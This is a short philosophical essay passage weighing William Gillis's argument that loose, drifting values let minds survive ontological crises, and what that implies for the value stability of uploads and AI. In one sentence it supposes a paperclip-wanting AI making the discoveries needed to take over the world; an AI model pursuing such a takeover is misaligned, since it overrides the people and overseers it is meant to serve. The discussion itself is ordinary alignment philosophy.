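William Gillis argues that holding values fixed is a flawed aim. In *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* (2016), Gillis says that humans get through ontological crises surprisingly well because their selves and values are loose. The person who makes coffee in the morning isn't quite the one who walks around in the evening, and neither has a single utility function. When a disturbing idea arrives, all these versions of the person consider it, including the hungry one and the distracted one, and so do the person's mental models of their friends. Some cope badly and others well, and their responses gradually blend together.

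Gillis reasons that if this is the only way to survive such crises, any mind capable of radical inquiry must be open to value drift. An AI that could never stop wanting paperclips would be unable to make the discoveries it needed to take over the world. An upload would likewise have to choose between keeping its values exactly as they were and understanding the world much better.

Much depends on that "if", because Gillis describes one way to survive a crisis and offers little evidence that there are no others. For example, if an old concept is one of Wentworth and Lorell's natural latents, the value can carry over to the new ontology without any looseness. The human cases are also doubtful evidence, since most of these people may only have patched their everyday model, as Dai thought.

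But Gillis is probably right that a mind with only one way of looking at things is brittle. That is a reason for an upload to enhance several copies in different ways, or to let some parts of its mind keep the old concepts while others experiment. Gillis's story gives less reason to think that the upload's values would survive, because the versions that do best are the ones that cope with the new idea, and these may not be the ones that remember what the person cared about. For example, a version could cope very effectively with the discovery that there are no persons by ceasing to care about its sister.

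Gillis doesn't find this prospect very frightening, and says that his own sense of self is now little more than the pursuit of understanding. An upload with that sense of self could change almost everything else about itself and feel that it had survived, but one that enhanced itself to look after the people it loved would have much more to lose.
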